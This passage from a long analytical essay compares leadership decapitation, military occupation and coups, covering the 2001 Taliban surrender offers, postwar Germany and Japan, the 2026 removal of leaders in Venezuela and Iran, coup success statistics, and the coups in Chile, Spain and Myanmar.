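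The opening strike missed Saddam, but the invasion took Baghdad and removed his regime. The regular army stopped fighting within weeks because its soldiers deserted, not because anyone ordered them to stop. Saddam had the authority to order a surrender in March 2003, but by December he had very little authority left. Ten years after the fall of Baghdad, the Baathists had not returned to power and American troops had left, but insurgents were still bombing Iraqi cities. In 2014 one insurgent group, the Islamic State, captured Mosul.

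### The fall of the Taliban

In Afghanistan the United States used even fewer troops. Several hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers joined the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan groups that still held part of the north, and directed air strikes on the Taliban's lines. The northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November 2001 and Kabul on 13 November. Only the area around Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, held out into December.

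*Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (Cohen, Preble and Toft, 2023) cites estimates that 8,000 to 12,000 Taliban fighters died that autumn and that the movement lost nearly half of its 60,000 men, though nobody knows the true number. Many of the rest went back to their villages or changed sides. According to the paper, most Afghans welcomed the foreign troops at first.

### The offers to surrender

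On 5 December Taliban leaders, including the defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, met Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan politicians in Bonn had just chosen to lead an interim government. The Taliban leaders agreed to give up Kandahar and their weapons. The next day Karzai announced an amnesty for ordinary fighters and said that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, would be safe if he renounced terrorism.

Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, rejected the arrangement at a press conference that day and hinted that the United States might stop supporting Afghans who accepted it. Gul Agha Sherzai, a warlord with American advisers, then seized Kandahar for himself. By 8 December Karzai was saying that Omar must stand trial.

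Historians can document the public part of this story well. Donovan (2001) reported Karzai's offer, Rumsfeld's refusal and Karzai's change of position as they happened. The usual story of a lost peace leaves out Karzai's complaint, which Donovan also reported, that Taliban soldiers had fled Kandahar with the weapons they had promised to hand over.

The evidence for what the Taliban privately offered is weaker:

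- **Omar's consent.** Gopal, in *Flash from the Past*, relies on interviews from 2010 with former Taliban and Afghan officials. They told him that Omar had given his lieutenants permission to surrender. In the reconstruction by the journalist Bette Dam, which Cohen and colleagues follow, Omar wanted a guerrilla war but left the decision to Obaidullah. In Dawn's *Warlord says Omar escaped trap laid by him*, the Afghan commander who negotiated the handover says that Omar abandoned the deal.
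- **The terms.** Gopal's sources say the leaders asked for immunity and promised to stay out of politics. Tayeb Agha, Omar's aide, told Brooking (2022), in *Why Was a Negotiated Peace Always Out of Reach in Afghanistan?*, that they also wanted to name three provincial governors.
- **American pressure in private.** Karzai told two journalists that Rumsfeld had telephoned him to demand that he withdraw the offer. In 2021 he denied to the BBC that the Americans had pressed him, and an aide to Rumsfeld said the two men did not speak that autumn.

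The former Taliban foreign minister, Wakil Ahmed Mutawakil, also came to Kandahar in early 2002 with a plan for a party of ex-Taliban that would support Karzai. The Americans imprisoned him at Bagram air base until late 2003. His case is well established, but the evidence for a wider decision by the Taliban leadership to seek reconciliation in 2002 is weaker, because the IPS report of it cites an unnamed former Taliban official.

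A deal with the Taliban might have weakened the insurgency, even if it had not prevented it. Brooking, a British diplomat who attended the Bonn conference, thinks the Taliban leaders were trying to survive and keep some influence, and that the victors missed a chance to bring some of them into the new order. Washington was not the only obstacle, because the Northern Alliance also opposed an amnesty. Omar might have fought on with a smaller following. But several of the men who wanted to stop fighting in 2001, including Obaidullah and Abdul Ghani Baradar, later ran the insurgency, and it would have been harder to organise without them.

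### The return from Pakistan

Many Taliban members who had gone home did not stay there. Sherzai's men hunted former commanders for money and revenge, and American forces offered rewards for the most senior. Gopal follows Mullah Ahmad Shah, a commander who had surrendered. Sherzai's men arrested him three times and tortured him, and his family had to buy weapons just to hand them over. He and his brothers fled to Pakistan and came back as insurgents. Akhtar Muhammad Mansur, the Taliban's former minister of aviation, also accepted the new government at first, but he fled, rejoined the movement and led it from 2015 until an American drone killed him in 2016. Former Taliban had reason to blame others for their return to war, but tribal elders and government officials gave Gopal similar accounts.

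The Taliban's leaders had a refuge in Pakistan that American ground troops could not enter. Brooking writes that Pakistan channelled more support to them because it worried about Indian influence in Afghanistan and saw that the war in Iraq was distracting the United States. By 2006 the Taliban were fighting large battles in southern Afghanistan. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan by 2011 but could not destroy a movement whose leaders lived across the border.

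Cohen and colleagues blame the insurgency in Afghanistan on what the Americans did there, such as night raids and alliances with warlords, and on the belief that the Taliban and al-Qaeda were the same enemy. They reject the common explanation that the invasion of Iraq took troops and attention away from Afghanistan. The timing supports them, because mistreatment of ex-Taliban began in 2002, before the invasion of Iraq. The Iraq war may still have affected how much Pakistan dared to do. The historian Carter Malkasian puts more weight on national identity, arguing that the Taliban could claim to be fighting for Islam against foreign occupiers and the government in Kabul could not. ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII-44* records that two political scientists found his argument unconvincing.

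In February 2020 the United States made a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban that did not include the Afghan government. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, as President Ashraf Ghani fled. Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 170,000 Afghans, Americans and allied personnel died in the insurgency.

By January 2002 Rumsfeld was saying that the campaign aimed to remove the Taliban from government, capture or kill its leaders, and capture or kill the leaders of al-Qaeda. The campaign achieved the first aim, but Omar and Osama bin Laden escaped. Organised resistance almost stopped after March 2002 but revived within a few years. Omar's lieutenants had enough authority to stop much of the fighting and offered to do so. Ten years after Kandahar fell, the Taliban was out of power but fighting across much of the country, and ten years later it governed again.

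### Germany and Japan after 1945

The Allies who occupied Germany and Japan in 1945 also disbanded armies and dismissed officials. In the American zone of Germany they removed hundreds of thousands of Nazi Party members from their jobs, and supporters of Bremer's first order had this precedent in mind. Almost no insurgency followed. The SS, the Nazi Party's armed force, had prepared a guerrilla organisation called *Werwolf*. In March 1945 it murdered the mayor the Americans had installed in Aachen, but it did very little after the surrender. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that dissolving an army and purging a ruling party must cause an insurgency.

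The defeated countries differed from Iraq in several ways:

| | Germany and Japan, 1945 | Iraq, 2003 | Afghanistan, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting before defeat | Years of war, with millions of soldiers dead | Three weeks | Two months |
| Surrender | Signed by commanders whom soldiers obeyed | None | Offered, then refused |
| Soldiers afterwards | In captivity, or disarmed under orders | At home, many with weapons | At home or in Pakistan |
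| Foreign refuge or help | None to speak of | Iran and Syria | Pakistan |

Japan's surrender was especially orderly. The Allies kept Emperor Hirohito, who had ordered it, on the throne, and Japan's own military ministries demobilised its troops. The Allies arrested Germany's last government in May 1945, but more than a million and a half American soldiers were in the country that month, along with British, French and Soviet armies. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave West Germans and Japanese a reason to prefer American occupation, and both were governing themselves again within seven years.

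Exhaustion alone did not always end resistance. Lithuania and western Ukraine had suffered terribly in the war, yet partisans there fought Soviet rule until the early 1950s, with little foreign help. They were resisting annexation and the seizure of their farms, and had never agreed to surrender to Moscow. A formal surrender wasn't enough either. The French army stopped fighting after the armistice of 1940, but the Resistance still formed. Germany and Japan were exhausted and had formally surrendered, and the western occupiers offered the population a future it could accept. In Iraq and Afghanistan the Americans won too quickly to exhaust their enemies, and in Afghanistan they also rejected the Taliban's offer to surrender.

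## Leaders removed in 2026: Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026. The United States left his vice-president and most of his officials in power on condition that they did what Washington wanted, whereas it had dismantled the defeated state in Iraq and rejected a surrender in Afghanistan. Eight weeks after Maduro's capture, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of his high command. Each operation removed the leader within hours. By 3 December 2026 Venezuela's government had let the United States take over its oil sales, while Iran was claiming that its mines had set tankers on fire in the Strait of Hormuz.

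### The raid on Caracas

Maduro had governed since 2013, and international observers considered the elections that kept him in power in 2018 and 2024 fraudulent. The United States charged him with drug trafficking in 2020. In September 2025 it began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). By then an American naval force had gathered in the Caribbean, so the Venezuelans had reason to expect an attack but did not know when.

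The bombing began at 1:50 a.m. *Aftermath of US intervention* (2026), from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), counts at least 47 dead among the Venezuelan security forces and 32 among Cuban military personnel in the country, though the full death toll is unclear. The Americans took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York to face charges. This was not a coup by the definition used for these cases, because foreigners removed him.

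Venezuela's supreme court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to assume the presidency on 5 January (Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?*, 2026). She first called the raid "barbaric" and a "kidnapping" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Snatches Maduro But Leaves Regime in Charge for Now*, 4 January 2026). President Donald Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition, and that Rodríguez could "pay a very big price" if she did not cooperate (Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro*). By 5 January she was offering "to collaborate" (AP's *Who is Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's interim president after Maduro's ouster?*, 2026).

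Trump could have backed Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election, or the opposition leader María Corina Machado, who won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. Some analysts think he preferred Rodríguez because she was less likely to lose control of the country. Before the raid, some observers had predicted that removing Maduro by force would cause chaos. In August the Congressional Research Service reported that this had not happened, though it warned that rival security forces and armed groups could still clash.

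### What stayed and what changed in Venezuela

Most of the governing system stayed. The new president's brother, Jorge Rodríguez, still led the National Assembly in November. Diosdado Cabello, whom the United States has also indicted, was still interior minister in August and probably controlled the *colectivos*, pro-government civilian militias. On 19 March Delcy Rodríguez dismissed the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, and the next day she replaced several senior commanders. But the new minister was a general who had run an intelligence service involved in repression. The UN human rights office said in March that the structures behind years of persecution were still in place.

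Government policy changed far more than its personnel. The United States works with trading companies to sell Venezuela's oil, puts the proceeds in accounts that it controls and passes money on to Caracas. A State Department official said in April that $3 billion had gone through these accounts, and in July Trump reportedly put the total from oil sales at more than $13 billion. Rodríguez's government has also:

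- loosened its ties with Cuba and Iran
- opened the oil and mining industries to private and foreign investors
- extradited Alex Saab, a close ally of Maduro, to the United States
- supported an American strike in June that killed the leader of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that Washington classes as a terrorist organisation.

In return, the United States lifted its sanctions on her in April.

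Political change has been slower. The government released more than 800 political prisoners between January and May, but Foro Penal, a Venezuelan human rights group, counted 382 still in prison on 3 August. Two earthquakes on 24 June killed more than 6,100 people and delayed talks with the opposition. The talks began on 6 August without Machado, who returned from exile on 25 October and wants an election in 2027. On 1 December Rodríguez promised pardons that month for people involved in political violence, according to dnoticias.pt's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (2026).

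Venezuela still had no date for a presidential election on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). In October, a State Department official had said that the country should renew its supreme court by the end of the year and its electoral authority soon after. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, and the constitution would give the country six months to call a vote.

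In *The Limits of Leadership Decapitation*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, retired US Special Forces colonel Ron MacCammon argues that the decapitation in Venezuela left the system in place, because the network of commanders, intelligence services and illicit money had not fractured. That is the right test if the aim was democracy. But Washington also wanted control of the oil and help against drug gangs, and it needed a working state to get them. Pizarro likewise relied on a working state when he used the captive Atahualpa's orders. Unlike Atahualpa, Rodríguez is free, gains from the arrangement and could go back on it if American pressure weakened.

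### The strikes of 28 February on Iran

In a 12-day war in June 2025, Israel had already killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and of its Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities killed thousands of people to suppress protests. Several neighbouring governments concluded that the regime was weak.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within the first hour, a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed Khamenei, who had led the country since 1989, according to AFP's *From Khamenei to commanders*. That day's strikes also killed the defence minister, the armed forces chief, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the official who coordinated the security forces from Khamenei's office. The Irish Times' *Khamenei is gone but Iran’s system is built to endure* reported that 30 key officials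 were killed at a meeting in the capital. Iran had expected an attack and prepared for the loss of its leaders, but still let many of them gather in one place.

Iran began retaliating against Israel, Qatar and Bahrain within hours. On 17 March Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Iran had fired over 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries, and that air defences had stopped the vast majority (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026)).

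### Named replacements and orders given in advance

The best account of how Iran kept fighting is in *Iran’s regime maintains its grip, despite devastating losses* (George and Ledur, 2026). European and Arab officials told The Washington Post in the first week that Iran had a "layered system", with several people appointed to take over immediately from any key figure who died. When the strikes killed the defence minister on a Saturday, for example, President Masoud Pezeshkian named a caretaker on the Monday. Iranian state media did not respond to reports that a later strike had killed the caretaker too.

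Iran had also reorganised its forces after the war of June 2025 so that they depended less on orders from the top. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described military units as "isolated" and acting on "general instructions given to them in advance". This explains how Iran could fire missiles within hours of Khamenei's death. Araghchi's description may also have been a convenient excuse, since Iranian strikes were hitting neighbouring countries that had not joined the attack.

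The police and the Basij, a volunteer paramilitary force that belongs to the Guards, were also hard to stop. Gregory Brew, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, pointed out that they use no heavy weapons and can leave their buildings before the bombs fall. In the first week, Iranians reported Basij patrols on motorbikes in city streets.

Units with advance orders can fight without hearing from their superiors, but they may also be hard to call off, and nobody can adjust their instructions when circumstances change. Most Iranian units did stop when the government agreed to a ceasefire in April, so the reorganisation had not cut them off completely.

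The first week also brought no visible defections. A senior European official told George and Ledur that there was "not a single sign" of any. Some members of the security forces had not reported for duty, but he thought they might have been ordered to avoid barracks. A senior Arab official said that Gulf governments had expected Khamenei's death to set off mass demonstrations and were surprised when it did not. These officials were relaying intelligence from a country under an almost total internet blackout, and they warned that a collapse could come without outsiders noticing the signs.

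Before the war, American intelligence agencies doubted that killing Iran's leaders would bring down the regime. Newsday reported that they expected the establishment to try to preserve continuity if Khamenei died, and that they saw no unified opposition ready to take over. After two weeks of bombing, sources told Reuters that American intelligence still did not think the regime was in danger of collapse (Middle East Eye's *Iran 'not in danger of collapse', say US intelligence sources* (2026)).

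### Mojtaba Khamenei's succession

Iran's constitution sets out what happens when a supreme leader dies. Pezeshkian took over temporarily, together with the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and candidates. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, had to choose a successor. Israeli strikes targeted the Assembly, so its members voted remotely. By 9 March they had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had survived the attacks, reportedly with injuries.

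His authority is hard to judge. According to a CNN report relayed by Hürriyet Daily News (2026), American officials believed in May that he was helping to direct the war and the negotiations through couriers and personal meetings, but were unsure how much power he held. By mid-June he had not appeared in public. State media announced that his father's funeral would be on 9 July, more than four months after the death.

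The attackers continued to kill senior officials. On 17 March strikes killed the security chief, Ali Larijani, and the commander of the Basij, and an Israeli strike killed the intelligence minister the next day. AI-assisted targeting, in which software sifts intelligence data and proposes targets, is meant to speed up such strikes. But a lack of targets did not hold the attackers back, since they had reached both Maduro and Khamenei in the first hours. With faster targeting they might have killed more of the replacements, but that could not have made the next one willing to give in.

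### The June agreement and the return to fighting

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, which Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) dates to 7 April and other accounts to 8 April. On 14 June Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a peace agreement under which both sides declared a permanent end to military operations. The two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June and left the harder questions, including Iran's nuclear programme, for later talks.

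The agreement held for about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In July the Trump administration notified Congress that the United States had returned to war, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

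Since then the two sides have traded limited strikes, and each has blockaded the strait. In October two container ships sank after missile attacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. On 17 November Iran attacked Kuwait and Bahrain with drones (The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 264*), and four days later it fired drones and ballistic missiles at Bahrain (The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 268*). On 3 December the US military said its blockade had redirected 163 ships. Trump wrote the same day that the United States had won the war in Venezuela "in one day" and was "kicking the hell out of Iran", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

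### Did the strikes succeed on their own terms?

Whether the attack on Iran succeeded depends on which aims it is judged by. On 28 February Trump said he wanted to remove "imminent threats", destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, "annihilate their navy", stop its allied armed groups from destabilising other countries and keep it from ever having a nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service (2026)). He also called on Iranians to take over their government. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) lists regime change among the attackers' stated aims. The administration denied seeking regime change, according to Newsday, but in March Trump claimed to have achieved it.

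The argument that the war succeeded rests on the damage it did. Brew estimated that by the end of the first week the attackers had destroyed most of Iran's navy, a significant part of its missile stockpile and its means of making more. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 15 June that the war had saved his country from "nuclear annihilation" (Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026)). In November Trump said he would do it again, because Iran could not be allowed a nuclear weapon (JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026)).

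Others think Iran's regime survived and hardened. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, applies the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that modern armed forces are too large and complex for anyone to direct from the top, so commanders lower down can carry on without their leaders. Killing a leader also doesn't guarantee that the successor will concede anything. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judged in August that Ahmad Vahidi, the new commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and his faction were guiding Iran's negotiating policy. In its view, the failure of the memorandum had further weakened Pezeshkian and others who favoured concessions, though they shared the regime's goals and mostly disagreed about how to reach them.

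Both readings can be true, because a government can lose ships and factories and also become less willing to compromise. The claim that the strikes met their aims is weaker. Iran lost most of its navy but has still been able to disrupt one of the world's main oil routes with mines, drones and missiles. The nuclear dispute was unresolved in September. By then the war had left US forces short of munitions, and operations up to 1 August alone had cost the United States $38 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026).

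Iran appears to be following a strategy of exhaustion. A European official told George and Ledur in March that Tehran knew it could not defeat the Americans and hoped to hurt them and their Gulf partners until they looked for a way out. Vice-President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of the Senate in the elections of 3 November, but Trump has not yet given up his demands.

### Changing a government's behaviour and ending its power to resist

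In Venezuela the Americans changed what the government did without destroying its power to resist. The army, the intelligence services and the militias survived the raid, and Rodríguez could have ordered them to fight. In Iran the attackers destroyed much of the government's power to resist, but it kept resisting with what was left.

One reason may be who survived. Rodríguez was already next in line, and she had good relations with American oil companies from her time as oil minister. In Iran, Trump said on 3 March that the strikes had killed "most of the people" the United States would have liked to see in charge. He still wanted a say in choosing the next leader, as he had in Venezuela. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, wrote that every layer of Iran's power structure opposed American influence and that its officials differed only by degree. If so, Iran may have had no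 one like Rodríguez for the strikes to spare.

The terms offered to officials also differed. Venezuela's officials could keep their jobs if they obeyed, and their president also escaped sanctions. Iran's officials had just heard Trump urge the public to overthrow them, so surrender offered them little. Iran could also retaliate in a way that would hurt the whole region. With so many differences between the two countries, nobody can say how far Iran's succession planning accounts for the result. A government that had replacements ready but had nothing to fear from surrender might have made a deal.

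The planning probably mattered most in the first days, when a state without agreed successors could have split between rival commanders. Also, no one outside the regime could exploit its losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Israeli Military Operations Against Iran* found no sign that an organised opposition had formed inside Iran. Some Iranians risked arrest to celebrate Khamenei's death in the streets, while thousands gathered in Tehran to mourn him.

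### Provisional answers

The raid on Caracas removed Maduro. His guards fought back, but organised resistance to the United States stopped within hours. Rodríguez had the authority to continue it but chose to cooperate. The ten-year test falls in January 2036. To pass it, the concessions Washington won would have to survive an election that has no date, a possible Machado government and at least two new American presidential terms.

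The strikes on Tehran hit Khamenei and most of the top commanders, but they did not end organised resistance, which resumed within hours and has paused only for ceasefires. Mojtaba Khamenei seems to have the authority to end it, because Pezeshkian needed his approval for the June memorandum. It is unknown how fully the Guards would obey him in a final settlement. The ten-year date for this case is February 2036. In late November 2026 Trump suggested that Iran had until the new year to agree to a peace deal, according to CBS News' *Trump says he's giving Iran "a chance to be smart"*, and the United States and Israel were discussing another offensive.

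## Coups: Chile in 1973, Spain in 1936 and Myanmar in 2021

Soldiers who seize power in their own country usually count on its ministries and barracks to keep working, as Venezuela's did after American troops took Maduro away. Coups are the kind of knockout blow that most often works. About half of attempts succeed, many in a day and without a death. Chile's armed forces took power in a day in September 1973. In Spain in July 1936, only part of the army joined the rising, and a civil war followed. Myanmar's army seized the government in one morning in February 2021 and was still fighting its own citizens five years later.

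### How many coups succeed, and for how long

The longest list of coups, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, runs from 1945 to early 2026. It records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, so about 54 per cent of attempts succeeded (472 of 880). Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, just under half of which (227) succeeded.

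The Cline list is longer than Powell and Thyne's partly because its rules are looser. According to the Cline Center, it includes 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. It also has a category for leaders who seize extra power while already in office, whom Powell and Thyne leave out. The two lists have similar success rates, but they are not independent, because the Cline Center used Powell and Thyne's data as one of its sources.

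If conspiracies count as failures, the success rate falls to 41 per cent, and many more plots must have ended unrecorded. Plotters who cannot find enough allies tend to give up, so the attempts that go ahead are probably the more promising ones.

Coup attempts fell from about 12 a year in the 1960s to at most three a year by 2016, according to On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. But 12 of the 18 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

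These are success rates for seizing power, since Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a study on its author's own website, finds that leaders who came to power in a coup lasted about 5.4 years on average. Leaders who illegally extended their own rule lasted about 10.8 years more. Some juntas fell within months, some rulers died in office, and a regime can outlive its first leader. Still, the typical ruler who takes power in a coup seems to fall well before ten years have passed.

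Thyne, Powell and colleagues argue in *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018) that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten the life of regimes that take power in coups. Other officers are also a danger to these regimes. General Abdourahamane Tiani, who took power in Niger in 2023, survived a coup attempt on 29 August 2026, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*. Powell and Thyne have added the attempt to their data.

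### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh gives the best-known explanation of why coups succeed or fail. He used a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejects two older theories.

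Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups treats them as battles won by the side with better tactics. Singh replies that both sides want to rule the country intact, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee when they start to lose. Other writers treat a coup as a kind of election among officers. But most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side more likely to win.

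Singh therefore calls a coup a coordination game, a term from game theory that he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an officer would lose 100 points by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and would gain 10 points by backing the government, which he prefers. He thinks the coup will win with probability *p*. If he joins it, he loses 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. If he stays loyal, he loses 100 × *p* on average but gains his 10 points. He does better by joining whenever *p* is above 0.55, so he will help overthrow a government he supports once he thinks the plotters are slightly more likely than not to win.

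Each officer's estimate of *p* depends on what he thinks the others will do, so anything that persuades them all at once that the coup is winning can make it succeed. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", and adds that officers also join the likely winner to avoid starting a civil war.

This is why plotters seize broadcasting stations. Singh told On the Media that plotters should shut down the stations they are not using and announce that they have already succeeded. Private messages work less well, because an officer who reads one cannot be sure that his colleagues have read it too. Governments can use the same method. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup by appearing on television in uniform to oppose it. In Moscow in August 1991 the plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, but his supporters spread reports that soldiers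 were deserting the coup. The plotters came to doubt their own men and cancelled the attack on the parliament building.

Rank helps for the same reason. Generals can telephone other generals, and junior officers expect to obey them. Singh found that the higher the rank of the leaders, the more likely a coup was to succeed. The political scientist Holger Albrecht also finds that coups by senior officers succeed much more often than coups by lower ranks. He adds that senior officers' coups usually preserve authoritarian rule, while successful coups by lower ranks sometimes bring it down.

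The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 is the main difficulty for Singh's theory. The plotters took over a national television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on another channel by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that several other coups have failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster. Orbach thinks Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is out of date, and that Singh was wrong to say that street protests don't matter. Singh answers that the Turkish plotters used television badly by having a newsreader read a statement that named nobody, whereas a general who shows his face persuades people that he expects to win. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test if any failed broadcast can be explained as a bad one.

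Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that his data leave out coups before 1950. In July 1944 German officers tried to overthrow Hitler and told their colleagues that the whole army supported them. The claim stopped working once people learned that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936 some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Orbach concludes that ideology matters more than Singh allows.

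Both cases can still fit a coordination game, because officers' shared reverence for Hitler or the emperor let each of them predict what the others would do. But strong convictions also change an officer's payoffs. If the officer in the example valued loyalty at 60 points, he would hold out until *p* reached 0.8.

### Chile: one command and one day

Chile had a failed coup and a successful one in 1973, less than eleven weeks apart. On 29 June 1973 Lieutenant-Colonel Roberto Souper drove tanks up to the presidential palace in Santiago. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander-in-chief, went into the street and ordered the crews to surrender, and the attempt was over by midday.

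Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his fellow generals. President Allende, a socialist whose government faced high inflation, shortages and strikes, replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he thought loyal. On 11 September the army, navy, air force and national police launched the coup together. The plotters had replaced the loyal heads of the navy and the police with Admiral José Toribio Merino and General César Mendoza. The navy seized the port of Valparaíso early that morning. Aircraft attacked the transmitters of radio stations that supported Allende, and the plotters broadcast a proclamation in the names of all four commanders.

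Allende gave a last speech over one of the few friendly radio stations still on the air. The police guarding the palace left. Jets bombed the palace at about noon, and he shot himself as soldiers came in. Workers and left-wing militants fought in a few factories and poor districts, but they stopped within days.

Souper had led one regiment against the head of his own army. Pinochet and his partners could speak for all the armed forces, so an officer who wanted to defend Allende had no loyal command to join. The United States had spent money to weaken Allende, but Chileans planned and carried out the coup.

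The junta closed Congress, banned the left-wing parties and set up a secret police force. Official commissions later recognised more than 3,000 people whom the regime had killed or made to disappear, and tens of thousands of survivors of political imprisonment and torture. Small armed groups formed, and one nearly killed Pinochet in an ambush in 1986, but none threatened the regime's control. In October 1988 about 56 per cent of voters refused him another eight years in office. He handed over the presidency in March 1990, though he kept command of the army until 1998.

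The 1973 coup in Chile overthrew Allende, and organised resistance ended almost at once. Allende still had the authority to command the armed forces, but they no longer obeyed him. He refused to resign, and after his death only the junta was entitled to give soldiers orders. Ten years later, in September 1983, Pinochet faced large protests but was firmly in power. The coup counts as a lasting total victory, and it took less fighting than almost any other victory in these cases.

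### Spain: half a coup and a civil war

General Emilio Mola planned the Spanish uprising of July 1936 against the Republic's elected left-wing government. Garrisons in Spanish Morocco rebelled on 17 July, and others on the mainland joined over the next three days. General Francisco Franco flew from the Canary Islands to take command in Morocco, where Spain had its best troops.

The government therefore had time to respond, and hesitant officers could see that others had not joined. Most of the army's senior generals stayed loyal. Of the eight who commanded its regional divisions, only Miguel Cabanellas in Zaragoza rebelled, and in several cities the plotters had to arrest their own superiors. The rebels won in Seville, where General Gonzalo Queipo de Llano had few men at first and used the radio to make his force seem larger. They also took Navarre, Galicia and much of Castile.

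The rebels failed to take Spain's largest cities. In Barcelona the Civil Guard and the Assault Guard, two police forces, fought them alongside armed trade unionists. The rebel commander there, General Manuel Goded, surrendered and told his followers by radio that they were free of any obligation to him. In Madrid the rebels shut themselves in a barracks, which police and workers stormed on 20 July. A naval radio operator in Madrid warned the crews of the fleet, and sailors on many warships overpowered officers who supported the rising. Most of the fleet stayed with the Republic.

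On the night of 18 July a new prime minister, Diego Martínez Barrio, telephoned Mola to offer a compromise. Mola refused, and the next government gave weapons to the unions. Each side now had territory, troops and a command, and neither could win quickly. German and Italian aircraft carried Franco's soldiers across the strait from Morocco, because the Republic's ships controlled the sea. Germany and Italy went on supplying him, while the Soviet Union sent weapons to the Republic. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

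Another coup helped end the resistance in March 1939, when Colonel Segismundo Casado overthrew the Republic's prime minister, Juan Negrín, who wanted to fight on. Casado hoped that Franco would negotiate with a fellow officer, but Franco demanded unconditional surrender. His troops entered Madrid on 28 March, and he declared the war over on 1 April.

The rising of July 1936 failed to take its main targets, Madrid and Barcelona, and organised resistance lasted for more than two and a half years. The Republic's ministers had the authority to end that resistance, but in 1936 the rebels offered them no terms to accept. Franco won through a long war of exhaustion and with foreign help. Ten years after the coup he ruled all of Spain, though a few thousand guerrillas were still fighting in the mountains in the 1940s, and he kept power until he died in 1975. Neither dataset covers 1936, so the Spanish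 coup is not among the failed coups they list.

### Myanmar: a bloodless morning and years of war

Myanmar's army had ruled for most of the years since 1962, and the constitution it wrote in 2008 reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for its officers. In the election of November 2020, the National League for Democracy, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won most of the remaining seats. The army claimed fraud but presented no good evidence.

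On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and other politicians. The army cut telephone and internet connections and announced on its own television channel that its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had taken power. No unit opposed him. Kurlantzick, in *The Revival of Military Rule in South and Southeast Asia*, calls the coup the most visible sign of a wider return of military power in the region. The coup succeeded by Powell and Thyne's test, which requires the plotters to hold power for at least seven days.

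The army was united, but much of the public resisted it. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike in the first weeks, and huge crowds protested in the cities. Soldiers shot protesters, killing more than a hundred on 27 March alone. In April the ousted members of parliament and their allies formed a National Unity Government, which announced an armed wing, the People's Defence Force, in May and declared war on the junta in September.

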